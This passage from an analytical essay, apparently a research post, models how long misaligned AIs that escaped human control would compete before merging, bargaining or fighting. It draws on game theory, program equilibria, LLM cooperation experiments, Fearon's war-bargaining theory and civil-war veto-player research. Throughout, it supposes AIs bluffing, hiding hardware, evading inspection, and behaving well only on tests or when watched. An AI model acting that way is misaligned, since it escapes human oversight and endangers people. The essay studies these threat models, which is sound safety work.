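All these formulas assume that AIs can state their goals. Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers that developers adjust through training. If such a network has goals, nobody can read them directly from those numbers. McCluskey and a commenter on Dai's 2019 post both raised this difficulty for mergers. The commenter added that AIs might find it easier than humans to break their promises, because a program can copy itself anywhere, while a person who cheats has a body that the police can find.

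Dai replied that AIs wouldn't have to write their goals down. They might only have to find the parts of their networks that encode those goals and optimize for a weighted average of the outputs. They would probably still need to understand how those parts work to set the weights fairly. He expected an AI whose goals were too entangled with everything else to lose out to AIs that were nearly as intelligent but had separable goals.

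A more general reply is that two AIs could negotiate a compromise in ordinary language and jointly build a successor that pursues it, even if neither had an explicit utility function. Humans do something similar when they raise children together, and noble families often arranged marriages to avoid damaging conflicts. But parents usually keep control of their property for as long as they can, whereas merging AIs would hand everything over to the successor as soon as possible. AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, might have an advantage because a compromise between simple goals is easier to specify and check.

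If two misaligned AIs build a joint successor, they don't need to read each other's goals, but each still has to know what the successor wants. They might be no better than their developers were at giving an AI the goals they chose. They could agree on a compromise, train a successor to pursue it, and get one that wants neither crystals nor theorems. Unless they had solved this problem, as the AIs that design Consensus-1 have, they would have to delay the merger or accept a serious risk of losing everything.

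More intelligence won't necessarily make it easier to trust a rival. One commenter observed that if superintelligent AIs are superhuman at everything, that includes cheating as well as cooperating. Dai thought they would also be superhuman at detecting cheats, so they might not cheat each other any more successfully than humans do. Dai's argument is a reason to doubt that mergers would be especially dangerous, but it doesn't explain why they would be especially safe.

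### Programs that read each other

Rivals might be able to cooperate without merging if they can read each other's code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described what he called a program equilibrium. Two players each submit a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

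In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and can get at most 1 point. Neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once.

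This arrangement is fragile because if one player adds a single blank space to its program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that instead look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. Each program considers proofs only up to a certain length. A suspicious program defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, while a trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect.

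With a high enough limit on proof length, two suspicious programs cooperate and two trusting ones defect. When Critch and his colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two suspicious programs would do, around 95% guessed wrong. Most thought each program would need to prove that the other could prove that the first would cooperate, and so on without end.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, avoids this endless chain. It lets the programs use a statement that refers to itself, roughly "if the programs can verify this statement, they will cooperate". The statement is true because a suspicious program cooperates once it has verified that the other will. It also has a fairly short proof, which both programs find. For trusting programs, the same reasoning produces a self-fulfilling proof that they will defect.

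The suspicious program can never lose out to a defector. But if a partner's code is too complicated for a short proof that it will cooperate, the suspicious program defects even when the partner would have cooperated. A trusting program, by contrast, can lose out to a defector. If it can only consider proofs of up to ten characters, for example, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving even that simple fact takes more than ten characters.

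Proofs can also be very slow to find. If the programs try every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But if both programs start with the right proof, they can check it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. Rival AIs that wanted a quick agreement could therefore write code that was easy to analyse and exchange the proofs along with it.

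*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a suspicious program playing a trusting one with the same limit on proof length. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, and in the paper's proof system the same swap turns any proof into another of equal length. So either both programs find the proofs they search for or neither does. If both did, the suspicious program would cooperate with a defector, which it never does. Both searches therefore fail, so the suspicious program defects and the trusting one cooperates.

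Duclaux and his colleagues also considered programs that see only part of each other. They proved that if each player can secretly replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent, the stable outcomes are the same as if nobody could read any code. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides then defect. A rival that tests an AI only on sample questions has this problem, because the AI can behave well on those and differently on everything else. In the researchers' experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation.

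A rival AI can send a copy of its code in minutes, but the other side also has to know what is actually running on the sender's chips, and inspecting them can take weeks.

### Experiments with language models

AI models are already fairly good at predicting what simple programs will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to read the code of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. When they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to about 84%.

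Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs that played against each other. They told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped. The agents rewrote their programs in each of ten stages, after reading their opponent's code from the previous stage. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

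The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated evolution by letting successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game, where agents collect coins on a grid, the agents that only tried to maximize their score took over. The programs read each other's code most in the first stage, and in later stages the agents relied more on what they had learned about their opponents.

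These agents had different instructions, so they are a slightly better model of rival AIs than the agents in the OpenAI incident. But they were all copies of Kimi K2, and they played small games with complete access to each other's programs, whereas real rivals would have more to hide.

Judging a program's behaviour from its code is much harder when people can write any program they like. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read their opponents' code, the three most successful ignored it and played at random. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes that tournament and tests a game with strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player decides whether to split a sum of money or keep it all. Nine strategies took turns as that player, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' texts and chose that player's move.

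All seven strategies that adjusted to the other player did better than the two that didn't. The one that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took everything came last, because only the strategy that always shared ever shared with it. Cooperation was attractive because a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. Even so, two of the more cooperative strategies took everything from each other. One punished players who were generous to exploiters, and the other punished anyone who took from the generous.

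Language models cooperate much less when they have no incentive to. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. All six consistently defected when they played a game only once and could not make a binding deal. Cooperation increased most when the players could agree to contracts that moved payments between them, or could let a neutral mediator act for them under rules they knew in advance. Repeating the games encouraged cooperation much less when the models faced a variety of partners.

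The researchers provided the mediator and enforced the contracts, so both were guaranteed to work. Escaped AIs would have no such help. These results suggest that AIs might cooperate readily once they had a reliable enforcer, but don't show how long AIs would take to build one.

### Handing over the hardware

In one proposal for merging, the AIs gradually transfer their resources to a successor and then shut down. The transfer resembles how the two sides in *AI 2027* swap their chips in step. A critic pointed out that each AI has a reason to let the other shut down first.

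A gradual handover also takes time. Suppose each AI gives up 1% of its hardware at a time, and inspecting each instalment takes a day. Neither side has to trust the other with more than 1% at once, but the handover takes a hundred days. With instalments of 10%, it takes ten days if inspections are just as quick, but each side risks ten times as much at every step. AIs that trusted each other less would therefore need longer to merge, which would give their relative strength more time to change.

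An inspector can check what is running in a data centre it can enter, but it can't be sure there isn't another one elsewhere. It would have to look for unexplained heat, electricity use or deliveries of chips. The search would be harder still if the rivals had spread beyond the Earth. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, but an inspector would need several months with today's rockets.

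Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. He suspected this process might stop when only two groups were left, because nobody else could act as the third party.

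## Why bargaining fails and how long fighting then lasts

Two AIs might be able to exchange a thousand offers in 17 minutes and still go to war. Political scientists have long puzzled over why states fail to reach a deal, because war destroys things both sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what could stop two rational governments from finding a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Much of the later research on why wars start and end builds on his answer.

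### The deals that beat war

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by a and B's by b. A's expected payoff from war is then p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b. Both therefore prefer a split to war when A's share is between p − a and p + b, which is called the bargaining range.

If p is 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A can expect 0.5 from a war and B can expect 0.3, so the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two losses. If each side lost only 0.001 by fighting, the range would run from 0.599 to 0.601.

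The narrow range may be closer to the case of rival AIs. Most of what they want is in space, and a war that wrecked every factory on Earth might delay the winner by only a few years out of billions. When the losses from war are that small compared with the prize, a slight disagreement about p can leave no split that both sides would accept. The range would be wider if the war might ruin both AIs for good. As Fearon points out, it would also be wider if they disliked risk, because each would then give up something to avoid the gamble.

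The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thought an indivisible prize was rarely a real obstacle, since rivals can add payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a bargain that both sides prefer to war. If only one prince can have a throne, and A would win a war for it with probability 0.6, a lottery could give A's candidate the same chance without the destruction. The difficulty is that the loser can back out and fight anyway, as with the coin toss between the paperclip and staple maximizers.

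The bargaining model applies only to rivals that can hurt each other. Goldstein uses it in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to study conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He excludes much stronger AIs because they would have no more reason to bargain with humans than humans have to bargain with ants. An AI far more powerful than its AI rivals would likewise have no reason to bargain with them.

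### Secrets and bluffs

The first of Fearon's main causes of war is private information, combined with a reason to lie about it. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. A would win a war 80% of the time against a weak B and 40% of the time against a strong one. Fighting still takes 0.1 from each side, so a weak B would accept a share of 0.1, but a strong B would need 0.5.

If A offers 0.5, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.1, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.9, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 0.3. The low offer gives A 0.6 on average, so A makes it despite an even chance of starting a war.

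A strong B would like to warn A, but a weak B would give the same warning. Fearon shows that in a simple bargaining game like this one, announcements don't change the risk of war if bluffing carries no penalty. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A state can make its warnings more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilizing its army, but that can itself cause the war.

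Bluffing makes war possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, the outcome depends on whether B happens to be strong, which A cannot know.

Rational rivals with the same information should agree about who would probably win. Human generals often disagree even then, because war is too complicated for them to analyse fully. AIs might analyse it better. But Goldstein expects humans and AIs to misjudge each other, because an AI's abilities are hard to measure and a war between them would involve new kinds of weapons. Both reasons apply equally to two AIs. He also expects AIs and humans to analyse information differently, which may be less of a problem between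 AIs with similar training.

### Revealing an advantage without losing it

Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia was almost certain it would defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence than Russia, and its leaders knew how far their army had improved. They repeatedly offered a compromise, which Russia refused because it thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack.

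Japan could not easily correct the mistake. Fearon points out that the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing its war plan would have helped Russia counter the plan. An AI with a secret weapon would face the same problem.

The neutral checker that merging AIs might use could also help here, if the rivals agreed on the inspection and on what A would gain from it before A revealed anything. B could make its promise visible by building it into a successor while A watched. But one critic of the idea pointed out that A tells B there is something to look for just by saying that it has an advantage. The procedure would also fail if A's secret were a way to cheat on binding promises.

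Another proposal was for the rivals to fight a small war over 1% of the universe, or to simulate the war, and accept the result as binding. A simulation would be accurate only if A included its secret, and a small war would expose the secret as soon as A used it. A would therefore agree only if it were sure that B would honour the result. One sceptic had a hunch that rivals who knew too little about each other to avoid a war might also know too little to agree to exchange information. He suggested a formal game that could test this.

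*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies programs that reveal private information only if the other program meets certain conditions. It proves that, under some assumptions, such programs can avoid wasteful outcomes without a mediator. Conditional disclosure helps most if an AI can prove its strength without revealing anything else. Strong AIs would then have good reason to accept an inspection, and a rival that refused one would look weak. Disclosure helps much less if an AI can prove its strength only by revealing a secret that its rival could use in an attack.

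### Deals that the stronger side would later break

Fearon's other main cause of war is a commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has secrets. Suppose nearly everything of value lies in the future, as it would for AIs that mainly want resources in space. A would win a war today with probability 0.5, but it is growing faster than B and would later win with probability 0.9. War would leave each side 0.1 worse off.

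B can expect 0.4 if it fights now. If it waits, A will later refuse anything less than 0.8, because A could by then expect that much from a war, so B will get at most 0.2. B therefore attacks, although an even split would have given each side 0.5 instead of 0.4.

A promise by A to take only half would not help, because A could break it after growing stronger. Only a deal that binds A before then can prevent the war. Fearon emphasizes that B fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it expects no attack.

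Powell gives a general condition for this kind of war. The rivals fight if the shift in power from one round of bargaining to the next is larger than the surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting. In the example, what A could secure rises from 0.4 to 0.8, a shift of 0.4, while the surplus is only 0.2. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.7, A could secure 0.6, so the shift would be 0.2 and B could get as much by waiting as by fighting.

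Powell describes the dangerous shifts as large and rapid, but for AIs the size may matter more than the speed. While B is still strong, A can give B most of what there is to share at the time in return for peace. Rivals whose prize is in space have little to share in the meantime, so a shift over ten years could be almost as dangerous as one over ten days. But a slow shift would leave more time to build an enforcer such as Consensus-1.

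A rising power can also limit its growth, or hand over some of its new strength, to avoid being attacked. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensating rivals for territorial changes this way. An AI could hand over chips, or shut some down, as in the AI Futures Project's treaty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on states racing to build superintelligence, treats commitment problems as the more serious of the two causes, partly because superintelligence would change the balance of power so much.

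An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. In the earlier example, A wins 60% of the time and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. If A instead wins 65% of the time when it strikes first and 55% when B does, the range of safe splits narrows to those that give A between 0.55 and 0.65. If the figures are 75% and 45%, no split is safe, because A would attack if it got less than 0.65 and B would attack if A got more than 0.55.

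Fearon doubted that weapons favouring the attacker are enough on their own to explain many wars, because the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914. His argument is weaker for AIs, whose weapons might change every few weeks. They could learn little from a month of peace about whether the next weapon would favour the attacker.

Some things rivals might trade are sources of power. If B gives up a chip factory today, A will be stronger in tomorrow's talks and can ask for more. A long series of small concessions need not lead to war. Powell found that a single concession guarantees fighting only if it greatly changes the odds of winning. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the concession must raise A's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. A factory that made most of the world's advanced chips might do that, but an ordinary power station probably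 would not.

Even a stable balance of power may take too many resources to maintain. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union could "drive us to war", even though he thought deterrence would work. Suppose an AI could keep half of space but had to use a fifth of its share for defence forever. It would have 40% of the total left. If a war destroyed a tenth of the total and gave the AI an even chance of taking the rest, it would end up with 45% on average. An armed standoff could therefore end in war even if neither side grew stronger or found a new weapon.

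### Racing to commit

The ability to make binding promises would solve the problem of the growing rival but create another, which Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Suppose again that any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than war. If A binds itself to refuse anything below 0.69, and B finds out in time, B's best choice is to give in. But B could instead act first and bind itself to give A no more than 0.51.

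Each side therefore wants to commit before the other does, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, they fight because both keep their commitments, even though neither has misjudged the odds.

Kokotajlo worried that this would push AIs to commit before they had thought carefully about the consequences. A human leader who makes a rash threat can usually find an excuse to back down, but an AI couldn't if it had rewritten its own code to make backing down impossible. The race to commit might end in less than a second, and the resulting war could last as long as both sides were able to fight.

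Yudkowsky replied that only foolish agents would reward someone for committing first. A sensible agent would refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose A can expect 0.5 from war, B thinks a fair share for A is 0.6, and A insists on 0.62. If B accepts slightly less than five times in six and fights otherwise, A does slightly worse on average than if it had asked for 0.6.

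This removes the reward for making excessive demands, but it doesn't guarantee peace. If A honestly believes that 0.62 is fair and won't move, they still fight about one time in six over a difference of two percentage points. AIs with different goals and histories may well have different ideas of fairness. They would also have to recognize this situation before either made a promise it couldn't take back.

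Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni argued in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) that great intelligence would not necessarily prevent costly conflict. AIs might still fight because they are unwilling to disclose what they know, cannot make credible promises, or make promises that turn out to be incompatible. Better technology for making commitments helps make promises credible but could worsen the problem of incompatible promises.

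Some AIs might not regard conflict as a cost, for example because they are spiteful and value a rival's losses. In Fearon's model, such an AI has a negative cost of war. If A had a 60% chance of winning, gained the equivalent of 0.15 of the disputed resources from the fighting itself, and B lost the equivalent of 0.1, A would demand at least 0.75 of the resources and B would concede at most 0.7. Inspections and binding promises wouldn't help, because no deal would be better than war for both. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce an AI like this.

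### What fighting reveals

If a war begins because one side has misjudged the other, fighting can correct the mistake. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war as a series of battles, with a chance to accept an offer before each one. The two sides settle on the first offer without fighting if each knows how strong the other is, but if one is unsure, they may fight until their expectations are close enough for a deal.

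Warring sides can settle once they roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, without agreeing on who would eventually win. This helps explain why most wars end in a negotiated settlement rather than total victory. Slantchev also found that a weak state with no hope of winning can still gain from a short war with a much stronger one, as long as the stronger state slightly overestimates the weak one's strength.

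Each side can learn as much about the other from offers as from battles. In the earlier example, a weak B would accept a share of 0.1, so a B that refuses it appears to be strong. But a weak B may also refuse, hoping for a better offer. Slantchev (2006) corrected a mistake in the original proof and found that a patient side of middling strength may imitate a strong one by making offers it knows its opponent will reject. AIs that care about the distant future would be patient, and might keep up a bluff for longer than a human government could.

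If B's offers and refusals reveal nothing about its strength, A has to learn from the fighting. Suppose A wins 60% of skirmishes against a weak B and 40% against a strong one. On the earlier numbers, A should make the generous offer once it is more than two-thirds sure that B is strong. Starting from even odds, A reaches that point when it has lost two more skirmishes than it has won. To be 95% sure, it would need eight more losses than wins. If B is strong, reaching the first point takes ten skirmishes on average, and reaching the second takes forty.

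These figures are illustrative, but they show why a war over information can end long before anyone is certain. The war's length also depends heavily on the kind of fighting. Ten skirmishes take less than two hours if each is a ten-minute attempt to break into a computer network, but more than two months if each is a week-long battle for a mine or a power station.

Fighting doesn't solve a commitment problem in the same way. B already knows that A is growing and that A's promises are worthless, so B learns nothing useful from fighting. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) criticizes the standard account of preventive war for not explaining how fighting makes a deal possible, short of one side's destruction. In the paper's own model, the sides have chances to negotiate throughout the war, but their desire for peace creates a new commitment problem.

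More information can even make war more likely. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims through much of the 1930s and made a series of concessions. As it learned more, it became convinced that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Powell uses this case to argue that some wars begin because uncertainty has been resolved.

A war over a shift in power could still be short if B removed its cause. If B destroyed A's chip factories in the first week, A would no longer expect to win 90% of later wars, and the two might settle. But if A could rebuild underground or on another planet, B would have to keep searching and fighting, and the length of the war would depend on how well A could hide.

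### How long human wars last

Most wars between states are fairly short. Powell cites a study of 78 such wars between 1816 and 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average. Thirteen lasted at least three years, and only six lasted at least five.

Civil wars often last much longer. In a 2004 study by Fearon, of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Fearon thought a lack of information could explain the early part of some civil wars but not the later years. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's tactics, strength and determination fairly well. Powell argues that large shifts in power can explain long civil wars, among other conflicts, because neither side can trust the other to keep a deal once the balance changes.

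The length of a human war in months is a poor guide to how long AIs would fight, because it reflects the time people need to recruit soldiers, move armies and replace losses. If a war between AIs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as a human one, a war that would have taken 15 months would last about five days to six and a half weeks. Building factories and moving machines would probably speed up less than planning.

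The difference between civil wars and wars between states may be a better guide. States can often make peace and keep their own armies and territory. After a civil war, the two sides usually have to live under one government, and at least one has to give up its weapons and trust the other. AIs that wanted to merge would face the same problem when they handed over their hardware. AIs that kept separate regions of space, with their own defences, would be more like states. If the comparison holds, rivals that insisted on merging could find it harder to stop fighting than rivals that accepted a border.

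Both counts also leave out rivalries that never turned into wars. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, competed for more than forty years without fighting each other directly. A similar standoff between AIs would count towards the competitive window.

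## How the number of rivals changes the length

The Cold War had two main sides, and most of the calculations so far have also assumed two rivals. If many AIs escaped human control, there could be twenty. It would then be harder for one AI to win outright, and usually harder for all of them to agree.

### What counts as one rival

The number of rivals can be much smaller than the number of programs running. A million copies of an AI that all want space filled with crystals, and don't care which of them does it, have nothing to compete over, so they can act as one party. But if each copy wants to own the crystals itself, they are a million rivals with the same design. Copies that start with a shared goal could also develop different goals if they keep learning from different experiences.

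Researchers who study civil wars have a similar problem, because many of the armed groups in a war may have little effect on whether it ends. In *A veto player theory of conflict bargaining* (2011), the political scientist David Cunningham counts only the "veto players", the groups that can prevent the war from ending until they are satisfied. *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2012), another chapter of the same book, requires a veto player to want a different outcome from the others, be cohesive enough to act as one, and have the military strength to keep fighting alone.

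Suppose five AI systems escape. Two have the same goal, and a third runs in a single data centre that any of the others could switch off. There are only three rivals under Cunningham's conditions, because the first two count as one and the third doesn't count.

Cohesion may be the hardest condition for an outsider to judge. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013), the political scientist Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham found that self-determination movements were much more likely to experience civil war if they were internally divided. An AI with a million copies might similarly sign a treaty that some of its copies ignored, so its rivals would want to know whether the copies still agreed with each other.

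### Checks, holdouts and rival coalitions

If every AI has to check every other, then with n AIs there are n(n−1)/2 pairs to check. The table assumes that the two AIs in each pair inspect each other's hardware at the same time and that this takes 35 days, as in the earlier merger example.

| Number of AIs | Pairs | Time if one pair works at a time | Time if each AI works with one other at a time |
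|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 35 days | 35 days |
| 5 | 10 | Nearly a year | About 6 months |
| 20 | 190 | About 18 years | About 22 months |

Counting pairs overstates the delay, because many pairs can work at once. If each of twenty AIs let in all nineteen teams of inspectors together, the inspections could finish in 35 days. But the AIs might refuse, since nineteen teams of enemy robots in a data centre could do a lot of damage.

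Agreeing on shares could take longer than checking, because any party whose consent is essential can hold out for more. Suppose five equally strong AIs face a war that would destroy a tenth of the resources they want. Each can expect 18% of the original total from fighting. If four have accepted 18% each, the fifth can demand up to 28%, so every AI would like to sign last. With twenty AIs, each can expect 4.5% from war, but the last to sign could demand up to 14.5%, more than three times as much.

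Small errors also add up. Suppose each AI overestimates its chance of winning by one percentage point. Two AIs would still find a split that both preferred to the same war, since their minimum demands add up to about 92% of the resources. With twelve AIs, the demands add up to slightly more than 100%, so no deal can satisfy them all. This example somewhat overstates the problem for large groups, because one percentage point is a bigger mistake for an AI with a small chance of winning. If each AI overestimated its chance by 2% of its true value, the total would be the same for any number of equally strong rivals.

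With three or more rivals, coalitions can form, and someone can always try to outbid them. Suppose three AIs are equally strong and any two can defeat the third. A and B agree to take half each and leave C with nothing. C then offers A 60% to switch sides, keeping 40% for itself. B, left with nothing, offers C an even split. Whatever the division, two of the three could both get more by agreeing to a different one, so the offers could continue indefinitely. The first pair to make a binding agreement would end the cycle, but that gives each AI a reason to commit before it has checked its partner properly.

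### New AIs that reopen a deal

A deal among the existing AIs might not last if someone builds another AI. If newcomers were about four months behind, like today's best open models, they could reach the rivals' starting level well before the rivals finished an enforcer that took nearly a year to build.

The original rivals could reserve a share of space for newcomers, but this would reward anyone who created one. They could instead ban new AIs, which would require watching every laboratory and large stock of chips, including any that humans still controlled. Even rivals that agreed on little else would share an interest in such a ban.

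Foreign states that join civil wars are a partial precedent for new AIs joining a conflict. David Cunningham (2010) found in *Blocking Resolution* that civil wars last substantially longer when foreign states join to pursue their own goals. These states add another party that must approve a settlement, and they generally suffer less from the fighting and gain less from negotiation than local rebels do. A new AI with hidden data centres might be equally hard to satisfy, but one with a single known data centre could probably be destroyed or bought off with small concessions.

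Cunningham's *Designing peace processes in multi-party civil wars* (2012) adds that peace doesn't last long after civil wars with many veto players. If the same were true of AIs, the first treaty among a large group might only interrupt the competition. A treaty with a reliable enforcer could last longer than most human peace agreements, but the AIs would have to keep the peace until they had built the enforcer.

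### Cunningham's evidence from civil wars

David Cunningham's *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) tests whether more veto players make civil wars longer. Using monthly data on all the parties to each civil war that began after the Second World War, he found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and the length of the war. He argued that more veto players prolong a war because fewer agreements are acceptable to all of them, everyone's strength is harder to judge, each has an incentive to hold out, and alliances shift.

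According to Knowt's anonymous summary, *Study Notes on Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, 90 of 288 internal conflicts involved more than two actors. Cunningham analysed his data with logit regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no event, such as a war ending in a given month, changes with other factors.

Cunningham's *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2011) reports that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two. This doesn't mean that wars with four veto players last four times as long on average. Cunningham has also estimated that one more veto player can reduce a war's chance of ending at any given time by two-thirds. If that chance otherwise stayed constant, this would triple the average length of a war.

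Cunningham compares Rwanda, where the two combatants began negotiating early and signed an agreement, with Burundi, where fighting went on for years before talks began and another decade passed before all the significant rebel groups had left the war. But a quick agreement does not necessarily settle a conflict, since Rwanda's agreement was followed by the genocide of 1994.

Long wars may also produce more veto players, as rebel groups split and outsiders join. And a dispute that is hard to settle for some other reason may attract more parties. Monthly data help show who was fighting before a war ended, but they don't rule out these explanations, so some of the correlation could remain even if extra parties caused no delay.

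We can't use these results to estimate how many days a war among AIs would last. But the bargaining problems behind them could apply to AIs, because an AI has as much reason as a rebel leader to hold out for a larger share. AIs might be better at judging each other's strength, which would remove part of the delay. However, *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* offers some evidence that wars last longer when the veto players are stronger or want more extreme outcomes. Misaligned AIs could be very strong and want very extreme outcomes.

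### When a larger group can settle faster

A joint successor would avoid most of the pairwise checks. If twenty AIs design one successor together, each has to inspect the design once, which takes 20 inspections instead of 190 mutual ones, and they can all inspect copies at the same time. They would still have to agree on the weights and guard against hidden hardware, although an enforcer like the one in *AI 2027* could help search for it.

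An extra rival can also act as the trusted third party that Dai thought the last two groups might lack, as long as it isn't secretly working with one of them.

A majority can force a holdout to accept a deal. In the earlier example, the fifth AI could demand 28% because its refusal would start a war of all against all. If the other four had already bound themselves to fight together, it would face a coalition with four times its strength. It might then accept much less than 18%. Only a holdout that could survive alone, or inflict unacceptable losses on the others, would keep its veto.

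Knowt's summary includes similar advice for human peacemakers, who should try to reduce the number of veto players and might do better to reach agreement with the stronger groups first. A few powerful AIs could settle among themselves and impose the result on the rest. If the AIs instead formed two opposing blocs, as in the strategy games Millidge described, there would again be only two main parties, although either bloc could split.

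### Whether many rivals deter the first attack

A larger group could also discourage its strongest member from attacking. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025), a blog post about artificial superintelligences, argues that each might fear retaliation by the others. An AI could stay hidden and collect only modest resources. This might prevent a war, but it wouldn't end the competition, because a hidden AI can't sign a treaty and the others could never be sure that their agreement included everyone.

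In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the first attack as a matter of timing. The leader's attack succeeds if

AT < LT + DT,

where AT is the time it needs to prepare the attack, LT is how far its rival lags behind, and DT is the time the rival needs to build a defence. Suppose the attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 days and the defence takes 3 days. The defence is ready on day 18, so the attack fails. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60 days, the rival has no chance to defend itself.

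The model assumes that both AIs take the same time to become capable of fighting, so this time does not appear in the formula. Takeoff speed can still matter if it changes any of the other three times.

In one example, the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days. The leader then has at least a 92% chance of winning if it attacks. With more rivals, it has to meet the condition against each of them and divide its resources among the attacks. Each AI also faces more possible attackers, which makes defence more attractive. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader is even more cautious, because a rival that is further ahead could destroy it while it prepares to attack.

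Suppose the leader has an independent 92% chance of defeating each rival. It would defeat all its rivals about 72% of the time if there were four, 47% if there were nine, and 21% if there were nineteen. But if the rivals use the same vulnerable software, one attack might work against them all, and having more rivals would offer little protection.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly assume that AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining, and that a completed defence stops every later attack. Their model therefore covers whether one AI wins early, and doesn't estimate how long the survivors would take to settle. If new weapons kept making old defences useless, the leader might get many more chances to attack.

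### The chance that one of the rivals is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humans would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population survives, about 10% of its members should be aligned, and they could speak up for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long, indecisive war among the AIs could reverse this advantage.

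Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that the developers of a single dominant AI would have to align it perfectly at the first attempt. With several AIs, one failure of alignment would not necessarily decide the outcome.

If each AI has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of n AIs is aligned is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10% for one AI, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Independence means that learning that one AI is misaligned doesn't change the probability that any of the others is.

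The assumption of independence is doubtful for AIs that developers train on similar data with similar methods. If one AI learns to behave well only when it thinks someone is watching, the others may learn the same thing, and similar safety tests may miss the problem in all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the shared method works for every AI and a 90% chance that it works for none. The chance of at least one aligned AI is then 10%, even with a thousand AIs. If we think this extreme case and full independence are equally likely, the chance that at least one of ten AIs is aligned is about 38%.

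More varied AIs would be less likely to share a flaw, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that they might also be harder to align with a single strategy. If variety made each AI's chance of being aligned independent of the others' but halved it to 5%, a group of ten would still have a 40% chance of including at least one aligned AI.

One aligned AI among ten might have little power. It could refuse to sign any agreement that left humans to die, which would delay a settlement if the others needed its consent. If the other nine could easily defeat it, they could settle without it.

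## How the length of the window changes the odds that humans survive

To live through a struggle among misaligned AIs, people have to survive the competition itself and then survive whatever the AIs do once they have settled. A longer competition leaves more time for a disaster, but it might also improve the terms people get at the end. A simple formula separates the two stages:

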